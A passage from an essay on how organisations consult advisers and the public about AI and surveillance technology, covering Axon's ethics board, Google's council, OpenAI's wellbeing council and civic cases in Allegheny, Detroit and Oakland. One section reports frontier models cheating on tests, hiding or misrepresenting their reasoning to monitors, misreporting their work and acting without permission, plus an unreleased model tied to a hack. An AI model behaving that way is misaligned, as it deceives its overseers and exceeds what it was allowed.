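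The board then spent more than a year considering a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, the majority accepted that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards, but thought some police forces would not enforce them. The board had also commissioned a research review, which found mixed evidence on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often.

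Days later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed that use. Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

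Nine of the 12 members resigned. On Sunday 5 June, one member told Reuters that nine of them were leaving. Axon said later that day that it was pausing the project "in light of feedback", and the group published its statement on Monday (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, and regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions (AP, 2022). Friedman called the announcement "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

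The vote did not stop Axon, but the threat of a public walkout and the wider reaction to the idea of armed drones in schools quite possibly did. But the members could use this threat only once. By April 2023 Axon was again describing long-term plans for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a drone manufacturer. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, and told The Markup that the idea was still at an early stage.

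Axon also replaced the board with a council that advises on "a limited number of products per year" and is led by one of Axon's own executive vice-presidents. The Markup found that Axon's website no longer carried the old board's recommendations and reports, and that the new council had not published any there.

Even the board's clearest success was temporary. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that Axon kept researching facial recognition after pausing it in 2019. In December 2025, AP reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing it on Axon cameras. Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Still, a six-year delay is a substantial result for a board that could only advise, and it may have prevented some wrongful identifications while the technology was less accurate.

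### Google's nine-day council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed before its members had advised on anything. The company announced the eight-member council on 26 March 2019. DIGIT reports that it was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects including military uses of AI and systems that treat groups of people differently.

Google wanted the members to "stress test" its internal policies, according to an account from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019). The company looked for people who knew things its staff did not, who would criticise it bluntly and who would change their minds when others had better arguments. It did not intend any member to represent a particular group.

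Many Google employees objected to one of the council's eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed LGBT rights. In a letter reported by CNN (2019), staff argued that her appointment put "proximity to power" ahead of the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) puts the number of signatories at 2,476. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google added a note to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) saying that it was ending the council, which "can't function as we wanted".

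Both sides had a point. A council whose members all agree is a poor test of a policy, and conservatives have a stake in AI too. But employees could reasonably ask why a group that might advise on discrimination should include someone who had campaigned against a bill to prohibit it. Google could have published its criteria and asked staff and outside groups for nominations before choosing anyone. There might still have been a dispute, but it would have happened before eight people had publicly joined the council.

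### What gives advisers influence

Advisers have a better chance of changing a product if they see it before the company has promised it to anyone. Axon's board saw the drone early enough to examine a small pilot in detail. OpenAI briefed its council on adult mode three months after Altman announced it. By then, cancelling the feature would have meant breaking a public promise, and Altman had already defended it against critics. In Butler and Dynes's experiment, people who had to explain their position became more likely to discount opposing views.

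Early access improved the advice from Axon's board, although it did not stop Axon from ignoring the board. The members could object to the drones and also specify what Axon should do if it went ahead. They wanted a human to make every decision to fire, officers to attempt de-escalation first, and local lawmakers to approve the drones before police used them. Conditional advice like this is useful because a company that rejects the main recommendation can still adopt some of the conditions.

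Publishing the advice lets other people use it. Axon's board wrote public reports, and its members thought these helped competitors, campaigners, police forces and legislators as well as Axon. OpenAI said it would share what came out of its work with the council, which let the company choose what to share. The January objection reached the public through a newspaper two months later. If the council had published it right away, investors and staff would have had the information in January.

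Companies have a fair reason to resist publication, since it could reveal unfinished products to competitors. They may stop showing such products to advisers who are free to publish. A reasonable compromise is to let advisers publish once the company has announced the product or dropped it, and to keep their reports on a website the company does not control. The former Axon members published their account of the vote through the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school.

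A duty to consult is useful only if breaking it has consequences. Axon broke its commitment to consult its board, and the members could only leave. Such a duty is harder to ignore when it is law, as in Oakland, California, where the city must put police surveillance technology through a public review. A duty to reply would restrict a company less than a veto does. For example, OpenAI could have told its council in writing what share of minors it was prepared to let through the age check and what evidence of dependence would make it stop. The members could then have checked the launch plan against that answer.

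Whoever appoints the members also has power over what they say. Axon could replace a critical board with a council under one of its own executives. By June 2026 OpenAI's page no longer listed Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, leaving six council members of the original eight. The page gives no reason, and there is no evidence that the change was related to adult mode. Fixed terms and a requirement to explain removals would at least make clear why members leave. Still, advisers chosen by a company may object to its plans, as all eight of OpenAI's did.

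A veto would have stopped adult mode in January and the Taser pilot in May. It would also have let eight people overrule four on a device that might save lives. Axon estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed. The company did not share the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure is realistic, but the board took the possibility seriously. A company that gave its advisers a general veto would probably choose more cautious members or show them fewer products. A narrow veto, perhaps over features that minors are likely to reach, seems easier to defend because minors are the least able to protect themselves.

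### The case for leaving the decision with the company

Companies argue that the people accountable for a product must decide whether to release it. If adult mode had harmed someone, the family would have sued OpenAI, not a psychologist on its council. Executives also have to consider things that advisers were not asked about. OpenAI chose its council for expertise in wellbeing, so the members were good at spotting psychological harm, but nobody on it was appointed to represent adults who wanted the feature. Many participants in OpenAI's ranking study had wanted it, and somebody has to weigh their preference against the council's advice.

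Altman's remark about the "moral police" is a weaker argument because it addresses the view that erotica is wrong, while the council objected that the product could harm its users and that children would get access to it. Film ratings also work partly because cinema staff can see the person buying the ticket.

Accountability is a good reason for a company to keep the final decision, but it does not justify announcing a product before asking the advisers or keeping their objections private. Companies are also more accountable to some people than to others. Investors could tell OpenAI's executives what they thought before the launch, but a teenager's parents could usually do so only afterwards, through a court. Courts can act only if there is a law to apply. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs,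 a lawyer who worked with the board, found it troubling that society relies on companies to set up such boards.

### When staff object

Employees often have more influence than outside advisers. They see products early, know how the tests went, and are hard to replace. Google's staff helped end an advisory council in nine days. OpenAI employees opposed adult mode alongside the company's council, and one former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue contributed to their decision to leave.

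Employees can also lose their jobs. TechRadar reports that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, lost that job soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI said the departure had nothing to do with those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but the timing alone could make colleagues more careful about what they say.

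By late 2026 employees were objecting to the release of whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Part of the problem is that training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them. Some advanced models also hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

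Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed out that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what most employees think, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees who own shares in their company normally gain from a successful release. This gives them a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes their warnings more credible.

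OpenAI did act on one such warning in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

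The researchers had an advantage over the wellbeing council because they could compare test results for two models, while the council had to predict how people would react to a feature nobody had used. OpenAI could quickly measure the age check's failures, and most accounts of why it shelved adult mode mention them. The council's other concern, dependence, may take years to study. Advisers who want to stop a product therefore have good reason to ask for a test with an agreed pass mark, although some serious harms will not show up in any test a company can run before launch.

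Blocking a release may not prevent harm. Mills reports that both companies have debated keeping future frontier models internal, and that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In the role-play example, not releasing the feature protected every minor, but an unreleased agent that can break into other companies' computers may harm people who have never heard of it. Customers and outside advisers are unlikely to know enough about such a model to object, so it is largely up to the staff who work with it to do so.

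## How organisations record and answer what they hear

The public learned from a newspaper report that OpenAI's wellbeing council had objected to adult mode. Most consultation participants have to rely on the organisation's own notes, and their words can change a great deal before they reach whoever makes the decision.

### From a meeting to a decision

Suppose the debt adviser from the earlier example, who knows that customers in arrears can miss a refusal for weeks, tells the electricity supplier that its chatbot should not handle requests for more time to pay. The comment then passes through four documents:

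| Document | What is left of the comment |
|---|---|
| Notes of the meeting | Charity opposes automated decisions on extra time; customers may miss refusals |
| Summary of all the meetings | Some concern about how the chatbot communicates refusals |
| Options paper for managers | Improve the refusal message |
| Decision | Approved: a clearer refusal message |

Each writer only shortened what the previous one wrote, and nobody lied. But the charity wanted the chatbot kept away from these requests, and the supplier's chatbot now refuses people more clearly instead. The project team may still count the comment as accepted.

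Comments get lost in other ways too. If the note-taker's form has headings for wording, speed and privacy, opposition to the whole idea goes under "other". A team that controls only the wording may mark an objection "out of scope" without passing it to anyone who controls the scope. A year later, an engineer may undo a change made in response to a comment by deleting an instruction without knowing why it was added.

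Percentages can also hide how many answers were neutral. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on AI and public space in Montréal, describes a workshop where residents compared an image generator trained on local preferences with the ordinary version. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the trained version, 300 favoured the ordinary one and 1,100 were neutral. A city could truthfully report that 70% of non-neutral judgements favoured the trained version, or that only a third of all judgements did. Mushkani recommends documenting disagreement and neutral answers instead of treating them as noise.

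### What a response record contains

A response record is a published list of the main points people raised, what the organisation did about each one and why. This is an invented entry for the supplier:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Point raised | The chatbot should not handle requests for more time to pay. People in arrears often stop reading messages and may not see a refusal for weeks. |
| Source | Debt-advice charity, meeting of 3 March. Fourteen customers made the same point in the survey. |
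| Decision | Partly accepted. The chatbot may grant requests but not refuse them. A member of staff will make every refusal and phone the customer. |
| Reason | In tests the chatbot wrongly refused one request in fifty. The supplier kept automatic approvals because customers who ask at night get an answer at once. |
| Date for review | 1 September, or sooner if staff fail to reach more than one in ten of the customers they refuse. |

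The charity can see that the supplier accepted its argument about refusals but not the one about approvals. It can also dispute the reason for the rejection, for example by asking how the supplier tested the chatbot. The review date matters because the supplier is guessing that phone calls will work.

Each entry should state the point in words that the person who made it would recognise. It can give the source as a group instead of a named person, since customers in debt and call-centre staff may not want the supplier to identify them. A consultation with 600 comments might need only 40 entries, if each one links to the original comments. Objections outside the consultation's scope also need entries, with the name of whoever received them. OpenAI did part of this when it gave reasons for adopting or holding back changes to its Model Spec.

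### The claim that official records filter out refusal

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that public bodies lose some kinds of input much more often than others. They read 22 documents on three American cases: police facial recognition in Detroit, Oakland's law on surveillance technology, and a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Pandey and Saxena's explanation draws on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify what they govern to make it "legible", or easy to administer. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it usually chooses the headings for its records before anyone speaks. Attendance figures and worries about data security fit those headings, but a demand not to build the system, or an argument that its premise is unjust, does not and so goes unrecorded. Pandey and Saxena call this the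 "legibility trap", and officials can fall into it while acting in good faith.

For each document, they coded whose voice appears, which words describe the public's input, which words justify the decision, where the community appears, and what is missing, which they found by comparing official documents with what people had said elsewhere.

### Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The first version used more than 100 factors from county records, including jail bookings and mental-health services, to score each child from 1 to 20.

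Pandey and Saxena say that service providers and other professionals stood in for the families the tool scores. As evidence, they quote a passage from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) about six project meetings, three of them early meetings for "key external stakeholders". They do not quote the part that follows, in which the county describes three open community meetings, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

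Pandey and Saxena also take their list of external stakeholders from an evaluation of how the county introduced the tool, reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). But that list is of people the evaluators interviewed, including service providers, foundations and a family court judge. According to the evaluation, the community meetings also included "consumer groups", which in American social services usually means people who use the services, so some parents may have attended. The evaluators also reported discussion of whether the tool could worsen racial or socioeconomic disparities. The official record therefore contains somewhat more than Pandey and Saxena suggest.

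They have better evidence about what the county did with the input. The county wrote that feedback from the meetings "has influenced the project throughout its development", but gave no example. One outside stakeholder told the evaluators that the presentation had not changed in two years. MuckRock's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool RFP Responses and Development Materials*, a public-records request, asked for the minutes of all six meetings, which an outsider would need to find out what families or their representatives said.

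Experts and staff got much better answers. Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from two academics and published a reply under numbered headings. On consent, for example, it replied that the tool used only data that the county already owned and call screeners could already see. Readers who think that owning data is different from having permission to use it this way can at least see which argument to answer. When call screeners complained that duplicate client numbers distorted the scores, the evaluators recorded the complaint and the date of the fix, November 2016.

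This contrast supports Pandey and Saxena's theory. A technician can correct a duplicate number, but the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting threatens the tool itself. They found no official document in which the county considered this objection as a reason to change the design. The closest the county came was in its FAQ, where it answered a question about whether using services always raises a family's score by saying that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. This is relevant, but the objection is about whether officials should judge families in this way at all, which statistics can't settle.

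Researchers did record that objection elsewhere. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2019 study of affected communities by Brown and colleagues, who included two of the tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. People close to the project had therefore heard the objection, although it is missing from the county documents that Pandey and Saxena read. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people who had been affected by child protection or worked in it. The researchers accept that some agencies have a good record of engaging communities, but say that agencies do not always adequately consider the people whom algorithms affect most.

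Allegheny County Department of Human Services now describes the tool's history more briefly. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page lists "community engagement" as one stage of a process lasting several years, but describes only the procurement, the ethical review and the evaluations in detail.

For later projects, the county published more about whom it consulted. It held discussions with families before launching Hello Baby, a 2020 programme that uses data to find families who may want support. The department's *Community Engagement* (2020) lists nine kinds of participants, from fathers to civil-liberties groups, and the themes they raised. One theme was that the county should not overpromise, yet the document states that "All input was incorporated into the development process". This is hard to believe, because fathers, funders, judges and the ACLU probably made some incompatible requests.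 The county again published a separate reply to the expert reviewers, *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), which took up their suggestion to examine fairness and bias in who was eligible.

In July 2026 Allegheny County launched a street team for 20 to 30 homeless people with severe psychiatric symptoms. The team uses a predictive model to find some of its clients. An appendix to *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026) lists 30 dates for meetings and visits since October 2023, mostly with doctors, outreach workers and other providers. Community members also attended two public sessions on how to spend money from opioid settlements, and the county credits those sessions with support for harm reduction, which became central to the service. Outreach workers reviewed the model's lists of possible clients. According to the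 appendix, the county used their feedback to refine the model in 2025 and to discuss individual cases before the 2026 launch, but the appendix doesn't include what the workers said. A response record would include at least one thing they asked for and one that the county refused.

### Detroit

In Detroit, opponents of facial recognition put their objection on the public record but lost the vote. According to Pandey and Saxena, the city signed its original contract for the software in 2017 without public input or council approval. In 2020 the council had to decide whether to pay for two more years of maintenance and upgrades. It postponed the vote to allow more discussion with residents, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software*.

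On 29 September more than 30 people spoke about facial recognition, and Metro Times reported that all but one opposed it. One speaker was a lawyer for Robert Williams, a Black man who spent 30 hours in jail after the software misidentified him, as WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy Detroit City Council approves ordinance to increase transparency* later recounted. The Detroit City Council approved the $219,984 contract by six votes to three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*.

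Tawana Petty of the Detroit Community Technology Project told the council that the city was using racially biased surveillance on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, who voted for the contract, said victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council thereby reduced a statement about racial injustice to one preference that others could outweigh.

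Their evidence for this is thin. For the hearing, they rely on a short radio news report, WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition* (2020), which quotes one sentence from Tate. Council members may have answered Petty at length, and the three who voted against the contract may have agreed with Petty. Some of Detroit's public bodies keep much fuller records. For example, the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners' *BOPC Virtual Meeting* (2020) is a line-numbered transcript of a meeting five days before the vote. But even a perfect transcript would only have recorded what Petty said, without answering it.

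How the city set up the vote was probably a bigger obstacle than how anyone recorded it. Most speakers wanted the police to stop using facial recognition, but a "no" vote would not have guaranteed that. The old contract had ended in July, but the city went on using the software, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension*. Metro Times reported that the city could have kept using it without upgrades even if the council had rejected the new contract.

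In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena point out that the ordinance exempts "exigent circumstances" and lets the police define them. Some exception for emergencies is reasonable, but the body that wants to use the technology should not decide what counts as an emergency.

### Oakland

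In 2016, Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission made up of residents' representatives. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation before it approves new surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights will be protected.

Pandey and Saxena call this a partial escape from the trap. They credit four conditions: the law allows for refusal before any consultation begins, the commission is independent of the police, the city has to justify the technology, and it must report every year. Local campaigning brought all this about. But the commission can only advise, and the power to refuse belongs to the council.

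In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to give the commission documents it had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to follow up on its requests.

A later dispute, which Pandey and Saxena's documents do not cover, tested the law again. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a contract with Flock Safety for cameras that read number plates, partly because of data-sharing risks, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). A council committee failed to approve the contract in November, but the full council approved it 7–1 in December.

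The council overruled the commission's advice to reject the contract but added conditions. Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License Plate Camera Network* lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a requirement to seek new bids within 18 months. The limits on sharing resemble the commission's concerns, so its advice may have improved the contract, although residents and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit were pressing the same point.

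### Losing an objection and overruling it

The City of Oakland published residents' comments in full, including calls to reject proposals. One resident asked why the council was proceeding after its own privacy experts had said no. The city has also written some refusals into law. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition.

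These examples contradict the strongest version of Pandey and Saxena's claim, that demands not to deploy a system are absent from every official record. Allegheny seems closer to having lost the objections, and better notes might have helped there. Detroit and Oakland recorded objections but overruled them, so opponents there would have needed more votes to change the outcome.

Records often appear to preserve an objection without giving it a specific answer. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026) shows how this can happen even in a strong system. In April 2026 a commissioner moved to recommend a police report on the grounds that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safeguarded. The motion used the ordinance's own wording, which satisfies the law, but someone who thinks the costs are too high still doesn't know which costs the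 commission counted.

Pandey and Saxena's study also cannot show how common the problem is, because they chose its three cases to illustrate different forms of it. They reply that carefully chosen cases can support a theory without being a representative sample. They add that one counterexample would refute their theory: a co-design process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. About 25 American jurisdictions had passed laws like Oakland's by 2021, so researchers could test the theory on many more cases.

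The coding also depends on judgement. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not publish how often they had agreed. Many of the differences were about what was missing, and their main claim depends most on those judgements. For Allegheny, all eight documents came from the county or people working for it. The comparison with what families thought therefore relies on research from outside the 22 documents, and that research cannot show what anyone said at the county's meetings.

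Documents also cannot show what officials considered in private. An official may have worried about the poverty objection and written nothing down. Pandey and Saxena say they are studying what institutions put on record, which is a fair aim, but researchers would also need interviews, emails or drafts to show that the record affected the decision.

### Participation-washing and honest limits

An organisation can keep a full record and still be participation-washing if the input could never have changed its decision. Pandey and Saxena cite two 2022 papers, *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* by Sloane and colleagues and *Power to the People?* by Birhane and colleagues, among work showing how participation can lend legitimacy to decisions that communities never had the power to contest. More workshops do not solve this if the organisation has already settled the main question,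 and they can make it worse because officials can then truthfully say they consulted the community.

Consulting only when participants share the decision would avoid some empty exercises, but it would also rule out useful ones. Arnstein's planners in Denver gave residents no vote but still dropped a bad plan after listening to them. The debt adviser's point about unread messages could spare households a good deal of trouble even if the supplier had already decided to launch.

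Limited consultation is easier to defend when the organisation states the limits in advance. Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI: Forging Shared Frameworks for Action*, warn that doing participation badly can be worse than not doing it. They want the organisers of each exercise to name the particular model, standard or deployment that public input could change. They also recommend Democracy Levels, a framework by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues for describing how much power an organisation has handed over. At the lower levels the public only informs the decision, as in the early exercises run by AI companies, while at higher levels the result is binding.

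The supplier could tell the charity, "We have decided to launch in June. You can still change how refusals work and how people appeal." The charity could then decide whether to attend, negotiate or go to the regulator instead. Stating a limit does not make it fair, because a company could openly exclude every important question and still advertise the meeting as consultation. If the charity attends and argues against launching at all, the response record should include that argument and the supplier's reason for closing the question.

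### A ledger that links input to changes and payment

A response record usually describes one decision, but AI systems change often, and an update can undo a promise. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a machine-readable record that follows each contribution through later versions of a system. For the supplier's chatbot, it could work like this:

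1. The supplier records the debt adviser's warning, along with how it recruited the adviser, what it paid and how it may reuse the contribution.
2. It links the warning to a change, the rule that only staff may refuse a request.
3. It links the change to a test. Engineers send the chatbot a set of requests and check that it never refuses one.
4. They repeat the test before every new release. If a version fails, the supplier can see which promise it is about to break.
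5. If the test catches a fault, the adviser can receive a "participation credit", which may bring further payment.

The ledger can also record "capability vouchers", which let authorised community representatives ask the organisation to limit or pause a feature. A voucher is binding only where the organisation has agreed to honour it, for example in a contract with a city.

The repeated test is the best part of the proposal, because it still works after everyone who attended the meeting has left the company. Paying people for it also makes sense, since a good test can be useful for years. Mushkani warns that payment could encourage people to game the system, or put pressure on those who need the money. It could also favour contributions that engineers can easily test, such as "never refuse by text", over ones like "do not automate this", which may leave nothing to test.

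Pandey and Saxena's argument similarly suggests that more detailed records can still leave out the same objections if the categories stay the same. A voucher that lets people pause a feature would help, provided they can use it before launch. A ledger should also record rejected proposals, even if no change or test is attached to them.

So far the ledger is a design. Mushkani based it on documents from four urban AI projects, most of which described participation in ordinary prose without clearly linking it to later changes. He checks that the format works and sets out how to evaluate it in future, but does not test whether it gives anyone more influence.

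### Consultation fatigue

People who keep contributing without a result may eventually stop. Pandey and Saxena quote Petty, who was "beyond exhausted" after years of organising against facial recognition in Detroit. They regard this exhaustion as a harm separate from anything the software does. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they argue that people need some response when they speak about injustice, and that repeated silence wears down their ability to act politically. They want agencies to treat a missing reply as a failure they must correct.

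One organiser's exhaustion is not enough evidence for such a general theory, and we cannot tell from the documents how much of it came from silence, from losing or from years of unpaid work. But the practical problem is real. According to Hoodline (2025), two of Oakland's privacy commissioners resigned in late 2025, frustrated that elected officials had pressed ahead with surveillance technology despite the commission's concerns. The commissioners had a legal role and their advice was on the public record, so a reply alone may not be enough if the answer is nearly always no.

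Others keep objecting. BridgeDetroit reported that many of the Detroit speakers, including Petty, intended to continue. In July 2026 Oakland residents wrote to the council again about the Flock cameras, this time to oppose giving police more reasons to search the data and to ask the council to end the contract.

Fatigue also affects what organisations learn, because the people who stay longest tend to have paid jobs in the field, flexible hours or unusually strong views. If the others stop coming, an official may take their silence for consent. Fewer complaints could mean that a system has improved or that people have given up complaining, and an organisation can find out which only by contacting some of those who left.

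The supplier can also ask less often, and should check what people have already told it before calling another meeting. If the debt adviser explained in March why customers miss refusals, the supplier need not ask again in September. It should instead tell the adviser how many customers its staff have failed to reach by phone.

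## Whether consultation improves AI decisions

The electricity supplier could check whether one promise is working by counting the customers its staff fail to reach by phone, but it could not tell from that count whether consulting the debt adviser led to a better decision. People who say that consultation "works" may mean that it changed a decision, improved a product, reduced harm or led people to accept the result as fair. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

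### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What the supplier could measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changed | Whether staff now make every refusal | The supplier may have planned the change anyway |
| The product improved | Wrong refusals per 1,000 requests | Customers who give up before asking don't appear in the figures |
| Harm fell | Households that go without heating after a refusal | A mild winter also lowers the number |
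| People accepted the decision as fair | Share of refused customers who say the supplier treated them fairly | People can be content with a process that harms them |

One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the supplier no longer lets the chatbot refuse requests, and its staff need nine days to deal with requests that the chatbot used to answer at once. The decision has changed and fewer refusals are wrong, but some households run out of money for heating while they wait. Those households may still say the supplier treated them fairly, because a person listened to them.

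Changed decisions are the easiest of the four to count, but by this measure a consultation that confirms a sound plan is a failure, and one that leads the supplier to abandon a sound plan is a success. A reworded message also counts as much as a cancelled product.

### The missing comparison

Suppose wrong refusals fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 requests in the six months after the supplier acts on the adviser's warning. It would be tempting to credit the adviser with all eight. But the supplier's engineers also installed a better language model in those months. If the supplier had kept the old refusal rules in a few similar regions, it might have seen the rate fall from 20 to 15 there. The new rules would then account for only three of the eight:

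(20 − 12) − (20 − 15) = 3.

Even this calculation tests the new rules and not the consultation, because a manager might have thought of the same rules after reading a few complaints. To test the consultation, the supplier would have to compare decisions made with and without it. For example, two teams could each write rules for refusals, with only one team meeting the adviser, and outsiders could judge both sets without knowing which team wrote which.

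A company that makes hundreds of small decisions a year could test whether consultation improves them by choosing at random which ones to consult on. If managers chose instead, they might consult only on their hardest decisions, which would make consultation look less effective than it is, or only when they were already willing to change their minds, which would make it look more effective.

The best-known AI cases lack this comparison. OpenAI's council was only one of several pressures on adult mode, and WeBuildAI's accuracy figure measures only how well it predicted people's choices. Collective Constitutional AI came closest by training two models that differed only in their lists of principles, but it did not test either model in everyday use.

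### AI systems that organisations abandoned

Dropping a system is the largest change that consultation could bring about. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They used a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and found 143 possible cases through a keyword search of how organisations had responded. They then removed cases that did not involve AI, or in which the organisation had only updated the system or later reinstated it, which left 91.

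Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of these decisions to drop AI systems (the paper's text gives 48 cases and a table gives 45). This is better evidence that public outcry can end a product than that consultation improves decisions. Organisations dropped 85% of the systems after deployment and only about 5% at the proposal stage. Much of the feedback was anger on social media, criticism from campaign groups or investigative journalism, mostly from people whom nobody had consulted.

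Chappidi and Singh suggest that the cost of earlier engagement looks more reasonable when compared with the cost of abandoning a deployed system. This is plausible, but it holds only if critics would have spotted the problem before launch and the company would have listened. Axon's ethics board warned the company about Taser drones, but Axon announced them anyway.

The researchers also surveyed practitioners, because projects that die quietly rarely reach a database of scandals. The 28 people whose answers they used described 12 AI projects that their organisations had abandoned, and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The reasons were very different from those in the database:

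| Reason for abandoning the system | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 9 |

A case could have several reasons. Practitioners most often cited development problems, including poor data, weak performance and having no reliable way to measure what the system was supposed to predict.

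In at least three of the 12 abandoned projects, people consulted through formal stakeholder engagement had told the organisation not to build the system. One project was meant to identify high-risk labour operations, and the other two were tools for software engineers. But all three also had technical problems. The labour team couldn't measure its target, so it might have abandoned the project regardless of the feedback. Two of the five projects that continued did so even though the respondent listed stakeholder feedback among the reasons to stop.

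Neither sample can show how often feedback leads a company to drop a system, because both were built to find systems that somebody had dropped or wanted to drop. A fair comparison would require knowing what share of the database's other 2,000 or so entries also drew public criticism. If about half of them did, criticism would be no more common among abandoned systems than among those that survived. The share could easily be half or more, because the database collects controversies.

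The stated reasons for withdrawing an AI system may also be incomplete. Critics complained that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, produced misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh found that the university's spokesperson cited only maintenance costs when explaining why it was taken down. Conversely, a company withdrawing a failing product may prefer to say that it listened to the public.

Abandoning a system also does not mean that people are better off. Chappidi and Singh point out that an organisation can drop a useful system for practical reasons, and that many suspended systems return. Uber stopped its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later ran them in Pittsburgh. Several surveyed practitioners also expected their organisations to revive the project, one of them if the team had "more time".

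The survey also covers only 17 cases, so two or three more respondents could have changed the order of the reasons. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks such as LinkedIn. The survey is mainly useful as a warning against judging consultation from public scandals alone.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI has published unusually detailed before-and-after figures on how ChatGPT answers people in distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped in the preceding months by writing ideal answers, analysing or rating the models' answers, or giving more general advice. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who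 between them had practised in 60 countries.

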